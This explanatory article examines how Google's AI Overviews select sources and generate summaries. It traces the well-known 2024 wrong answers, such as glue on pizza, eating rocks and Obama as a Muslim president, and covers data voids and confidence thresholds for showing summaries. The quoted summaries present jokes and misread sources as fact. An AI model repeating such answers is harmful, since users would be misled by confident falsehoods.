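# Google AI Overviews and the quality of the sources behind AI search summaries

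## How an AI Overview is made

AI Overviews are short summaries that Google Search places at or near the top of a results page. One of Google's Gemini language models writes the text, and links beside it lead to web pages that are meant to support it.

Google announced the feature as the Search Generative Experience at its I/O developer conference in May 2023 and offered it as an opt-in trial through Search Labs, its site for unfinished features. On 14 May 2024 Google renamed it AI Overviews and released it to the general public in the United States. Within days people were sharing summaries containing advice to put glue on pizza and eat a small rock a day. Google still expanded the feature to six more countries, including the United Kingdom and India, in August 2024. It was available in more than a hundred countries by the end of October 2024 and in over 200 countries and territories by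 May 2025.

The audience grew as AI Overviews reached more countries. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) reported more than a billion users, and at I/O 2026 Google reported 2.5 billion a month. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains that users can't turn the feature off, though after each search they can select a "Web" filter that shows only text links. The 2.5 billion figure is therefore closer to a count of people who come across the summaries than of people who want them.

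Google also offers AI Mode, in which the generated answer fills the page and the user can ask follow-up questions. AI Mode answers a much wider range of searches than AI Overviews do, and the two may use different models and show different links for the same query.

### From the search box to the summary

This section uses the example search "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which comes from Google's guide for website owners.

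Google's system first decides whether a search should get a summary, a step Google calls triggering. Google says it shows one when a generated answer would add something to the ordinary results and it has high confidence in the answer's quality. Most searches don't qualify. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent 55,393 trending searches to Google in March and April 2026 and got a summary for 13.7% of them. For searches phrased as questions, the share was 64.7%.

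It is unclear from the published conditions when the system makes this decision. Confidence in an answer is easier to establish once the answer exists, so the system may sometimes draft a summary and then withhold it. Xu and colleagues found a possible sign of this in the code of seven results pages, which contained a hidden message that no AI Overview was available. Seven pages is very little evidence, and the message could just as well indicate a technical failure.

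If the lawn search qualifies, Google turns to its index, a stored record of pages that its crawlers have already visited. *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a Google document for website owners, gives the latest description of what happens next. Schwartz (2026) quoted it at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, on the trade site Search Engine Roundtable. The system starts with the ranked results for the query, checks whether they are relevant, and gives the model snippets from those pages.

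Google usually uses "snippet" to mean the short extract under an ordinary search result. The guide for website owners is looser, describing Google's systems as reviewing "the specific information" from the retrieved pages. It's therefore unclear how much of a page reaches the model. This matters for quality because an extract can easily leave out a line that marks an article as a joke or limits a piece of advice to a single product.

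An AI Overview can use a page only if Google has indexed the page and is allowed to show a snippet from it, and the site is included in Google's generative search features. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a control that lets a site opt out, and Google promises that using it will not affect ranking elsewhere in Search. When a careful publisher opts out, AI Overviews lose a good source and have to be made from the pages that remain.

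The model may also write additional searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn query, Google's examples are "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". These searches run at the same time and each retrieves its own pages from the index, so the answer to the gardener's one query may draw on the results of four. This helps with a question that has several parts, but it also adds a source of error, since one of the extra searches can be about a subject with little reliable material even when the original query had plenty.

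A customised Gemini model then writes the summary, working alongside the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. The model used depends on the question and the date. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* on 12 November that Google had begun using Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest AI Overview questions. Measurements from the spring, including those of Xu and colleagues, predate that change.

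The new model also arrived two days into a core update, a broad revision of Google's ranking. Schwartz objected to the timing, arguing that the two changes should not overlap if the summaries depend on ranking as closely as Google says. Anyone who saw the cited pages shift that week would have struggled to tell whether the new model or the core update was responsible.

Google says the model puts the response together from the search results and "then cites and links to the pages that support the information", a step Google calls corroboration. Taken literally, this means that a linked page agrees with the summary but isn't necessarily where the sentence came from. Which links appear also depends on ranking signals, the layout of a phone or desktop screen and the variety of the sources, so a page that shaped the wording may not be among them.

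### Answering from documents and answering from memory

The general name for this design is retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding: a system first fetches documents, and a language model then writes an answer from them. The usual contrast is with a chatbot that answers from memory. (Many chatbots can now search the web too, so the contrast is really between two ways of answering.)

"Memory" here means what training has left in the model's internal numbers. MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026) reported Google's explanation that generative models predict a likely sequence of words rather than retrieve facts. If such a model is asked who chairs the local council and answers from memory, it will produce the name that its training text made likely. That name may be one election out of date, and the answer will have no source link.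 With retrieval, the council's current web page can be part of the model's input, and the reader can open the same page to check the answer.

Even with retrieval, the model writes every sentence by predicting words. The retrieved text only makes some continuations much more likely than others, so the model can still drop a "not", attach a number to the wrong product, or fill a gap in the documents with something plausible.

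In its 2025 paper, Google argued that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate" in the way other language-model products might, because they show only information supported by high-quality web results. Even if that were entirely right, a summary could still be wrong without hallucinating if it faithfully repeated a bad page. On its public help page, Google warns more bluntly that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

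### What changed from the featured snippet

Google showed answers above the links long before it had a language model to write them. The older format, the featured snippet, copies a passage from one web page into a box, with the page's title and a link. For the lawn search, it might show a paragraph from a garden centre's advice column.

A featured snippet can be badly wrong, either because the page is wrong or because the passage is misleading out of context. But the words are the publisher's own, and the reader can see who the publisher is and check with one click that the passage is on the page.

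When a model merges several pages, it writes new sentences, which may well appear on none of the cited pages. If two pages disagree, the summary may follow one, blend both or hedge, and the reader may not learn about the disagreement.

Merging can also create errors that no single page contains. Suppose one page recommends a spring treatment that stops weed seeds from sprouting, and another recommends sowing new grass in spring. Each is reasonable advice on its own, but many of those treatments also stop grass seed from sprouting. A gardener who follows a summary that lists the two as consecutive steps may get no new grass.

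An AI Overview can answer a question that no single page covers, which is Google's case for the format. One quoted paragraph could not answer a four-part question, for example.

### Good source, supported claim, true claim

People who call an AI Overview "reliable" may mean any of three things. Source quality is how reliable the cited page or its publisher is, by some stated measure. Support means that the cited page backs up what the summary claims. Accuracy means that the claim is true.

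In an invented example, an AI Overview about lawn care includes advice to wait four weeks after using a weedkiller called Brackenol before sowing grass, and it links to one page. Whether that page supports the advice is a separate question from whether the advice is correct.

| The linked page | Good source? | Supports the claim? | Claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university's gardening advice gives four weeks, which is correct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
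| The university's advice gives four weeks, but the maker has since changed the formula and the wait is now six | Yes | Yes | No |
| The university's advice correctly gives six weeks, and the model got the number wrong | Yes | No | No |
| The university's page is only about mowing, though four weeks happens to be correct | Yes | No | Yes |
| An anonymous forum post gives four weeks, which is correct | No | Yes | Yes |

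The three also take different kinds of work to check. A researcher can rate the university without reading the summary. Someone who knows nothing about lawns can test support by comparing the two texts. Accuracy takes the most work to check because it requires evidence from outside both texts, such as the label on the current bottle.

A study that finds AI Overviews cite respectable websites has not shown that the summaries are accurate. Xu and colleagues split the summaries they studied into 98,020 claims and found that the quality of a source and whether it supported the claim were largely independent in practice, so better sources alone would do little to fix sentences that misreport them.

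### What Google has described and what it has not

Google has described when it generally shows a summary, how it uses ranked results and query fan-out, and how it writes the summary and selects links. It also states which pages are eligible and publishes a guide of more than 180 pages for the people it hires to rate search results. The missing information is mostly the detail an outsider would need to predict or check a particular case. Xu and colleagues point out that Google doesn't publish the thresholds for triggering a summary or the list of topics on which it withholds summaries. Google also describes fan-out without giving the number of extra searches a query sets off, and describes link selection without explaining how much weight quality carries against layout and variety.

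Regulators have pushed for more disclosure. In February 2026, Google (2026) argued in a submission to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about a proposed fair ranking rule that it already gave publishers abundant information and that the proposed disclosure duties were "broad and onerous". A separate rule followed in June. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to explain in clear language how it attributes material to publishers, and the legal text, the *Publisher CR Notice*, adds that Google must explain how it ensures and measures the factuality of its generative features. The attribution document that Google released in November covers both subjects. Schwartz's *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles* (2026) lists several other documents released with it, including a statement of ranking principles and an explanation of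 how training a model differs from grounding its answers.

Google's 2025 paper describes AI Overviews as showing information "backed up by top web results". Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear in the first-page results for the same search. They concluded that AI Overviews draw on a different pool of sources from Google's ordinary ranking and prioritise them differently.

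That may be right, but query fan-out could produce much the same number. A page that ranks at the top for "remove weeds without chemicals" may not appear on the first page of results for the gardener's original question, and the summary could cite it without using a separate ranking system. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing which extra searches the system ran for each query and what they returned.

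## Tracing the errors of May 2024 to their sources

Outsiders can't see the extra searches behind an AI Overview. But when a summary is wrong, they can often work out which step failed from the query, the summary's text and the links beside it.

Tracing an error starts with the exact wording of the search, because small changes can alter the answer. The next step is to compare the summary with the pages it linked to or, if a screenshot has cropped them out, with a page whose wording closely matches. If the falsehood is on the page, the system either selected a page it should have excluded or treated a joke as fact. If the page is accurate, the model misread it or added something of its own. If nothing serious exists on the subject, the first mistake was showing a summary at all.

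For Tom's Hardware's *17 cringe-worthy Google AI answers demonstrate the problem with training*, a reporter searched for "health benefits of nose picking", got a summary suggesting that eating mucus may help prevent cavities and stomach ulcers, and opened its sources. The idea came from the main source, a section of Wikipedia's article on nose picking about what some scientists claim. The reporter also blamed the query, since a search that assumes there are benefits may get a list of them even when the evidence is questionable.

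### Which screenshots were real

Most of the famous examples reached the public as screenshots, which anyone can edit. On 30 May 2024 Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, published Google's account of the errors and complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots". She said that the dangerous answers circulating about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression had never appeared in AI Overviews.

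The depression screenshot seemed to show Google suggesting a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge and crediting a Reddit user with the idea. The New York Times corrected *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) because an earlier version had wrongly described that result, which a Google spokeswoman said was fake. Quartz presented it as a real answer in the same article that quoted Reid's denial. Neowin's *Google's new AI Overviews in Search are already generating major factual errors* (2024) reported the fake dog screenshot as genuine and gave an apparent source, the lyrics of a fictional Beatles song. A plausible source doesn't prove that a screenshot is real, because a forger can start from the source and write the summary to fit.

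Google had an interest in disowning the worst examples, and outsiders can't inspect its records. But Reid acknowledged the answers about glue and rocks in the same post, which makes her specific denials somewhat more credible.

She encouraged anyone who came across a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. That is good advice, but it works much better in one direction than the other. If a second person gets the same answer, the case is strong. If they don't, the screenshot may be fake, or Google may have removed the summary in the meantime, or the model may simply have written something different this time. The Associated Press (2024) asked Google which wild mushrooms to eat, then asked again about a week later, and got two different texts. (A mycologist at Purdue University found problems in both.)

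The fake screenshots matter a great deal for tracing errors, because Google's system didn't produce them and there is nothing in them to repair. A case should therefore count as evidence only once someone independent has reproduced the search or Google has admitted to the answer. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*, thought the fakes were "beside the point" because once Google really is telling people to eat rocks, almost any screenshot seems believable, which is fair as a comment on public trust.

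AI Overviews did give the three best-known wrong answers. An AI researcher and a newspaper each got the answer that Barack Obama was a Muslim president, and Google told CNN that it had removed that answer, as Duffy reported in *Google Search's AI falsely said Obama is a Muslim*. Newton reproduced a version of the answer about eating rocks. The evidence for the answer about putting glue on pizza is mainly screenshots and Reid's admission.

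### Glue on pizza

The technology writer John Gruber (2024) quoted part of Google's answer to the search "cheese not sticking to pizza". It suggested mixing cheese into the sauce, which Gruber considered wrong in itself, and then stirring in an eighth of a cup of "non-toxic glue" to make the sauce stickier.

People soon found a match for the glue advice in an eleven-year-old Reddit thread called "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily". Landymore reported in *The Reason That Google's AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza* that the matching comment had only eight upvotes. The thread's top comment sensibly blamed too much sauce.

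More of the joke's wording appears in The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*. Its author promised that glue would "add a little unique flavor" and recommended Elmer's school glue, though any glue would do "as long as it's non-toxic". The summary kept "non-toxic", which sounds like a safety precaution, and dropped the remark about flavour, which is the plainest sign that the writer was joking. (A non-toxic glue is one that probably won't poison a child who swallows a little. Nobody makes it as an ingredient.)

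Landymore found it hard to see why the system had chosen this comment. It may have done so because the comment looks more like an answer. It gives an ingredient and a reason for using it, while "Too much sauce, bro" contains no instructions.

Explanations of how the joke got into the system also differ. Landymore blamed training models on whatever companies can scrape from the internet. Both he and 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* connected the answer to a deal under which Google pays Reddit for its users' posts. Retrieval is a simpler explanation, because the thread's title is nearly a paraphrase of the search and a search engine would probably find it. The published evidence doesn't rule out that the model had also memorised the comment. The difference matters for repairs, because deleting the thread from the training data would leave it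 in Google's index, where later searches could still find it.

The web has plenty of ordinary advice about pizza, but the system wrongly chose an anonymous comment as a source of cooking advice. The model then made a second error by interpreting the comment literally.

### A rock a day

Gruber recorded this search as "how many rocks should i eat". According to the summary, geologists at UC Berkeley recommend eating at least one small rock per day for the minerals and vitamins. It added that "some say" eating pebbles regularly is a bad idea because they can get stuck in the large intestine. Newton got a version that recommended one to three rocks.

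The advice to eat rocks comes from The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, but the page Google linked to belonged to ResFrac, a geological software company. ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) reproduces the opening of the Onion article. The company posted it because the geophysicist in the Onion's photograph was one of its advisers. In May 2024 it added a cheerful note welcoming "our AI visitors" and thanking The Onion. The rest of the page's text doesn't name The Onion and has only a link labelled "Read the full article".

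Anyone who knows The Onion would recognize an article on its site as satire. ResFrac's name on the copy is misleading because a geology company looks like a reasonable source for what geologists recommend. A system that scored only the publisher might well have rated the copy above the original.

The reposted text also contained clues that it was satire. It lists a five-pound cobblestone among the recommended rocks, suggests hiding rocks in peanut butter or ice cream, and ends with Americans going to hospital after trying to eat boulders. Even a short extract from the top would have included a complaint that the American diet lacks sediment, which alone would be enough for most people to get the joke.

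The warning about pebbles isn't on ResFrac's page. Either the system had also retrieved a more sensible source or the model supplied the warning from memory. In both cases the system had information that cast doubt on the advice attributed to the Berkeley geologists, but the summary presented the conflict as a difference of opinion.

Google's ordinary results apparently included the same joke, but One Foot Tsunami's *Warning* (2024) points out that the source was easier to see there, which made Google seem less confidently wrong. The ranking system may therefore have worked as usual. It is fair to answer a silly question with a link to a joke, but not with a paragraph of dietary advice.

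Google made two mistakes here. It showed a summary for a search that matched almost no serious material, a condition known as a data void, and it treated satire as factual reporting.

### The Muslim president

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked Google how many Muslims had been president of the United States. The answer was "The United States has had one Muslim president, Barack Hussein Obama." Obama is a Christian, and the claim that he is secretly a Muslim is an old conspiracy theory.

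Mitchell checked the citation, a chapter in an academic book, and told the Associated Press (2024) that the chapter didn't claim Barack Obama was Muslim and only referred to the false theory. The National, a newspaper, got the same answer from Google. In *Google takes down incorrect AI answer that says Obama was first Muslim*, deHahn (2024) identified two pages that the answer linked to. One was the chapter, Rebecca Anne Goetz's "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?", and the other was a Wikipedia page on the religious affiliations of US presidents, which mentions the conspiracy theory.

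Neither is a bad source. The chapter belongs to an Oxford University Press collection whose editors, according to Reading Religion's *Faith in the New Millennium*, brought together seventeen scholars of religion, nearly all professors. A rule that admitted only reputable publishers would have allowed it.

The error most likely came from the chapter's title. Without its question mark, the title is very close to the sentence Google displayed, and the summary used the same full name, "Barack Hussein Obama". If the system passed the model only a short extract from the book, the title may have been most of the information the model had. The Wikipedia page could also have contributed, if the model repeated the theory but left out the words that mark it as false. Nobody outside Google can settle this without seeing the text the model received.

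The National repeated the search without a question mark, and Google correctly answered that there had been no Muslim president. DeHahn doesn't report running each version more than once, so the difference may have been due to the punctuation or to chance. Futurism's *Google's AI Is Churning Out a Deluge of Completely Inaccurate, Totally Confident* (2024) reported that Sarah Scire of Nieman Lab got a third variant, which wrongly added that Joe Biden, a Catholic, had "no formal religious affiliation".

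Google had made nearly the same mistake eight years earlier without a language model. In January 2016, a historian asked Google what religion Obama was, and described the result in a post on Oxford University Press's blog. The answer box showed "Muslim" in large letters above a line from Wikipedia that began "Though Obama is a practicing Christian". The box was as wrong as the 2024 summary, but it showed the correction directly below the error, while readers of the 2024 summary had to open the linked pages to find it.

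### A comedy column and a list of alumni

Two other answers have convincing sources, though the proof that Google displayed them is weaker.

Futurism described a summary that said a sexual practice boosts the immune system and attributed the claim to a 2018 study by the University of California, Santa Barbara. The source was an article in "The Daily Stench", the comedy section of the student newspaper. As with the rocks error, the summary presented a joke as fact, although here the joke was still labelled as comedy.

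The New York Times reported an answer that gave 2005 as the year Andrew Jackson graduated from college. Jackson, the seventh president, died in 1845. The date matches an entry in *Presidential Badgers*, a light-hearted page from the Wisconsin Alumni Association. The page begins with the claim that thirteen US presidents attended the University of Wisconsin, followed by "Well, sort of". It then lists graduates who share presidents' names, including "Andrew Jackson, Class of 2005" and a John Adams with 24 degrees. Popular Science's *Google's AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don't.)* includes a similar summary about John Adams. The list is accurate, but a model that received it without the introduction, or did not take the introduction into account, would make this error.

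### How well Google's explanation fits

Reid argued in her post that AI Overviews seldom invent things, a claim Google repeated in its 2025 paper. When they are wrong, she wrote, it is usually because the system misinterpreted the query or "a nuance of language on the web", or because little good material was available.

This list of causes explains the errors fairly well. The errors based on the glue comment, the chapter title and the alumni list all came from misread language. The rocks answer came from both a shortage of good material and a failure to notice that the question was absurd. Each of these false statements was based on a real page.

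Google's explanation is less convincing where it relies on the searches being rare. Reid pointed out that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and a spokesperson told reporters that many of the examples were "uncommon queries". Newton replied that asking about a president's religion, or about cheese sliding off a pizza, is an ordinary use of Google, and that the old search engine had handled such questions fine.

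Nick Heer went further in Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* and called the reasoning almost circular. Google advertises AI Overviews with rare searches, such as a request for a week of cheap microwave meals for a student in a dorm, and then blames rare searches for the feature's failures. Heer is right that rarity explains little. But Google's account is still partly right, because the results depend on how much serious material exists, however many people have typed the question. Few people ask for that exact meal plan, but the web is full of microwave recipes from which to build one, whereas the most relevant page on eating rocks was a joke.

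Google's claim about invention also needs some qualification, because the chapter did not support the summary's statement about Obama. The design is meant to prevent such unsupported statements. Whether this one counts as a hallucination depends partly on the definition. Mitchell complained that the system couldn't detect that its citation didn't support the claim.

Some of the errors that reporters got first-hand have no known source. An Associated Press reporter asked whether cats had been on the moon and got the answer that Buzz Aldrin had deployed cats on Apollo 11. That could be another joke treated as fact, or the model could have made it up. CNN asked about the sodium in pickle juice and got 342 milligrams for eight fluid ounces but 690 for three. Those figures might come from pages about two different brands, in which case the model combined them even though they conflicted. The famous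 errors are a poor sample for judging how often the system makes things up, because people could trace an error only if it had a source.

Chirag Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought Google deserved little credit for the distinction. He told the Associated Press that a summary can invent nothing and still pass on falsehoods, and finding good information is supposed to be Google's core business.

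Reid's most debatable phrase is her statement that the AI Overview about eating rocks "faithfully linked" to one of the only websites that tackled the question. In its favour, the link was real and led to the source of the advice. A suspicious reader could have followed it to ResFrac and from there to The Onion. The page also supports the summary in the narrow sense that it contains a recommendation to eat a small rock every day.

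The page recommends eating rocks only as a joke, and neither The Onion nor ResFrac meant it as advice. A faithful summary would have said that the recommendation was satire. Google's summary left that out and attributed the recommendation to real-sounding experts. The link to the page doesn't excuse this, because it helps people who already doubt the answer, and they are the least likely to follow it. Google's own fixes also suggest that the summary was at fault, since they included not showing summaries for nonsensical questions like this one.

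Each of these errors had at least one fairly simple check that would probably have stopped it:

| Wrong answer | Source | Step that failed | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add glue to pizza sauce | Joke comment in an old Reddit thread | Choosing the source, then reading it literally | Look for the same advice on an established recipe site |
| Eat a small rock every day | Onion article reposted by ResFrac | Deciding to show a summary, then reading satire literally | Require at least one serious source, and look for earlier copies of the text |
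| The US has had one Muslim president | Scholarly chapter, probably its title | Reading the source | Compare the claim with the body of the chapter |
| A sexual practice boosts immunity | Comedy section of a student newspaper | Choosing the source, then reading it literally | Read the section label and look for the supposed study |
| Andrew Jackson graduated in 2005 | List of alumni with presidents' names | Reading the list without its introduction | Compare the date with Jackson's death in 1845 |

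## Deciding which searches should get a summary

The first defence against a bad AI Overview is triggering, the decision whether to show a summary at all. Withholding the summary would have stopped the advice about eating rocks, even if the model still couldn't recognise a joke. But it is hard to know in advance which searches shouldn't get one.

### Searches with little behind them

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines data voids as search terms for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 people. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page was mostly filler that weather and directory sites generate automatically for every town. Golebiewski and boyd thought that, with so little competition, almost anyone could get a new web page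 into those first results.

Ranking doesn't solve this, because some page always comes first, even when all the results are poor. A summary made from that page looks like any other AI Overview.

Odd searches, like the one about eating rocks, often turn up few or no sensible pages because nobody has had a reason to write them. A related problem arises when a search assumes something untrue, because pages that share the assumption tend to match the search's wording better than pages that would correct it.

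In April 2025 people found that if they searched Google for an invented phrase followed by the word "meaning", it would explain the phrase as a real saying. The best-known example was "you can't lick a badger twice", which an AI Overview explained as a warning that you can't trick someone twice. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) reported the same behaviour with phrases its writer had just made up, and the blogger Simon Willison got a confident explanation of "A swan won't prevent a hurricane". Unlike many of the 2024 screenshots, these examples are well documented, and Google didn't deny them.

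Google told Android Authority that when little material exists for a search, its systems look for the most relevant results available and sometimes show a summary "to provide helpful context". A month earlier, Google had described improvements meant to keep AI Overviews off such searches.

The guess about the badger phrase was reasonable, and a person might well interpret it the same way. The mistake was to present the phrase as an established idiom when the results page showed that Google had found no match for the exact words. The lack of an exact match means very little for an ordinary ten-word question, because people rarely phrase things identically, but it is close to decisive evidence against a supposed saying, which is a fixed string of words. A general test for thin results could easily miss this signal, while a test designed for searches about sayings would probably catch it.

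Google had already tried to detect data voids in its ordinary results, sometimes placing a warning banner above them when its systems lacked high confidence in their overall quality. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1.4 million searches that people had shared on social media, each run in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. The low-quality banner appeared for 0.021% of the searches in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third, although the results had barely improved.

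The banner was also inconsistent. When Robertson and colleagues repeated the searches that had produced one, about 3% of the banners disappeared between one check and the next, some four hours later, and the search results didn't explain why. A model they trained on Google's banners flagged 29 to 58 times as many searches as Google had. Some of those are presumably false alarms, but a simple cut-off based on the average quality of the websites gave a similar total. AI Overviews may use a quite different detector, but Google's summaries depend on recognising voids, and its record of doing so is poor.

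### How sure is sure enough

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs 20, and showing nothing scores 0. (The numbers are invented.) If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for showing a summary is

*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 21*p* − 20,

which is above zero only when *p* is more than 20/21, or about 95%. A system that is right 90% of the time sounds good, but over a thousand searches it would gain 900 points and lose 2,000.

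Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the general rule that if a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*. They proposed it for the tests developers use to compare language models. Most of those tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that abstains when uncertain.

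The threshold moves with the stakes:

| Search | Value of a right answer | Cost of a wrong one | Show a summary above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which band recorded a song | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| The example above | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| A child's dose of a medicine | 1 | 200 | 99.5% |
| The example above, when the ordinary links already answer the question | 0.2 | 20 | 99% |

The last row shows why Google should combine its two conditions for a summary, added value and high confidence, in one calculation. The less a summary adds, the more confident Google should be before showing it.

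Real summaries also make many claims, so small risks of error add up quickly. Xu and colleagues extracted about 13 claims from the average AI Overview. If each had a 99% chance of being true, and the errors were independent, the summary would be free of error only 88% of the time. To raise that to 95%, each claim would need about a 99.6% chance of being true. Requiring every claim to be true is somewhat too strict, since a wrong release date in a paragraph about a film does little harm.

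This arithmetic helps only if the confidence figure is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. The model must also act on the figure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment with Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, which could decline to answer. Given no threshold, it answered unless its confidence was below about 39%, which would be sensible if a wrong answer lost only 0.6 points. Google would have to impose a threshold near 95% on such a model.

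A single model may be able to use several confidence thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method in which the prompt states the required confidence and the model either answers or abstains. In principle, a search engine could then require near-certainty for searches about medicines and accept much lower confidence for searches about music.

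Retrieval makes models less likely to decline a question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study with several Google authors, compared models answering with and without retrieved documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents and only 18.6% when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. The documents raised the number of right answers, but the models often answered wrongly when the documents didn't contain enough information. These are old models, and newer ones may behave better. Still, the finding suggests that a void is dangerous because a few loosely related pages may be enough to make a model answer when it would otherwise have declined.

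Joren and colleagues also built a check that could run before an answer appears. A second model classifies whether the retrieved text contains enough information for a definite answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did this correctly for 93% of 115 difficult examples. Combining such a check with the answering model's own confidence raised the share of correct answers, among the questions answered, by up to 2–10%. But the check is designed to ignore whether the text is true, so the reposted Onion article would pass because it gives a definite answer to how many rocks to eat.

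### Google's rules and the measured rates

After the errors of May 2024, Google announced better detection of nonsensical searches and new restrictions on searches where the summaries weren't helpful. It said that it aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news and that it had added "triggering refinements" for health, without describing them. Its 2025 paper is a little looser about news, saying that summaries "may not appear" when up-to-the-minute accuracy is critical. The paper also describes efforts to keep summaries off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. It doesn't include health among these, but for health and money Google promises higher standards for sources and, on many searches, a reminder to consult an expert.

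The caution about news makes sense because a breaking story often begins as a data void. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Golebiewski and boyd describe how people on Twitter and Reddit then rushed to link the killer to the left-wing Antifa movement while there was little else to find. Within hours Newsweek published a headline attributing the claim to far-right media, but search results cut the headline off before the attribution. A summary written that afternoon would have had to rely almost entirely on this kind of material.

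Google doesn't publish how often its rules withhold a summary, so outsiders have to run searches and count the summaries. Xu and colleagues collected the trending searches that Google lists for the United States, in 19 categories, every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026. They ran each one from Virginia in a fresh browser with no history. Of the 55,393 searches, 13.7% returned a summary. Many were repeats, and counting each of the 32,608 distinct searches once raises the share to 16.0%.

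The wording of a search greatly affected whether it got a summary. Summaries appeared for 84.3% of searches beginning with "how", 47.9% of those beginning with "who", and 3.4% of two-word searches. Fortune (2025) reported a similar pattern from an earlier study, in which summaries appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more.

Politics had a low rate, 7.5%, which Xu and colleagues interpret as consistent with Google's caution about sensitive subjects. Caution probably explains part of it, but beauty and fashion had an even lower rate, 3.5%, and travel had a similar one, 8.7%, though neither is especially sensitive. If people mostly search for trending politicians by name, politics would have a low rate even without a special rule. Comparing only questions, topic by topic, would test the policy better.

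In the trending sample, 26.6% of health searches got a summary, but Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) report in *Does the Citation Matter?* that 96.4% of their 3,611 health questions got one in September. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of searches. Their questions were detailed, with a median length of 31 words, and came from a medical test set. The trending sample was half sport and contained only 278 health searches of any kind.

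| Searches | Study | Share with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Trending, politics | Xu and colleagues | 7.5% |
| Trending, all topics | Xu and colleagues | 13.7% |
| Trending, health | Xu and colleagues | 26.6% |
| Trending, six or more words | Xu and colleagues | 58.1% |
| Trending, phrased as a question | Xu and colleagues | 64.7% |
| Long health questions | Agnoli and colleagues | 96.4% |

The Spiegel Scholars Program's *Google AI Overviews Decoded* reports a small test in which 43% of 160 searches got a summary. The rate was 98% for searches seeking information, 40% for commercial ones, 35% for those looking for a particular site and 0% for those aimed at buying something. The 43% is the average of those four rates, so a different mix of searches could have produced almost any figure.

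Google may also have shown more summaries in September than in April, and the two studies collected their pages by different methods. Neither rate is an estimate for all health searches. The higher rate is more relevant to a worried parent who types out a whole situation, and it shows that Google's refinements for health rarely lead it to withhold a summary.

Of the summaries that Agnoli and colleagues collected, 327 had no sources. Sources were missing from 6.4% of summaries for questions they classed as low risk and 17.6% for high-risk questions, which include possible emergencies. Some links may have been lost during data collection. If not, Google is showing summaries without visible sources in the cases where its own rules give the strongest reason to withhold them.

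### The disputed cutback of 2024

BrightEdge (2024), a company that sells search-marketing software, announced in June that Google had cut the share of searches with AI answers from 84% to under 15%. The two figures don't describe the same thing, though news coverage understandably connected the reported drop to the AI answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks.

The 84% figure comes from the trial period and includes searches where Google only offered to generate an answer or showed a collapsed one. BrightEdge dated the start of the decline to mid-April, about a month before the public launch. 9to5Google gave a more useful starting point of roughly 40–50% for the first rollout, and a fall from that level to 15% would still be large. Nieman Lab later reported a further drop in BrightEdge's data, from 11% on 1 June to 7% on 30 June.

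*The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reports that Google disputed the figures. A spokesperson said they didn't match what the company had seen, probably because BrightEdge used a narrow set of searches that didn't represent Google's traffic and included people who had opted out. The objection is reasonable, given how much the choice of searches matters. But the article gives no alternative figure from Google, and Google had announced new restrictions two weeks earlier. Some cutback almost certainly happened, but its size is unknown.

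Goodwin's *Google AI Overviews visibility drops, only shows for 15% of queries* reports BrightEdge data on the share of queries that show AI Overviews in each industry. The share fell from 36% in January to under 1% for restaurants, and from 30% to under 1% for travel. Healthcare fell only from 76% to 63% and remained the highest. If these figures are roughly right, Google mostly removed summaries where they were least useful and kept them in the field where a mistake could do the most harm, so the cuts don't seem to have been aimed at reducing risk.

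### What withholding costs

At 90% accuracy, withholding every summary removes nine right answers for each wrong one. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, but not if it does only five times as much. Joren and colleagues found that leading models were right 35–62% of the time even when the documents they were given didn't contain enough information to answer the question, partly because the models already knew the answer. Blocking all such answers would be sensible for medical searches but probably too strict for searches about pop music.

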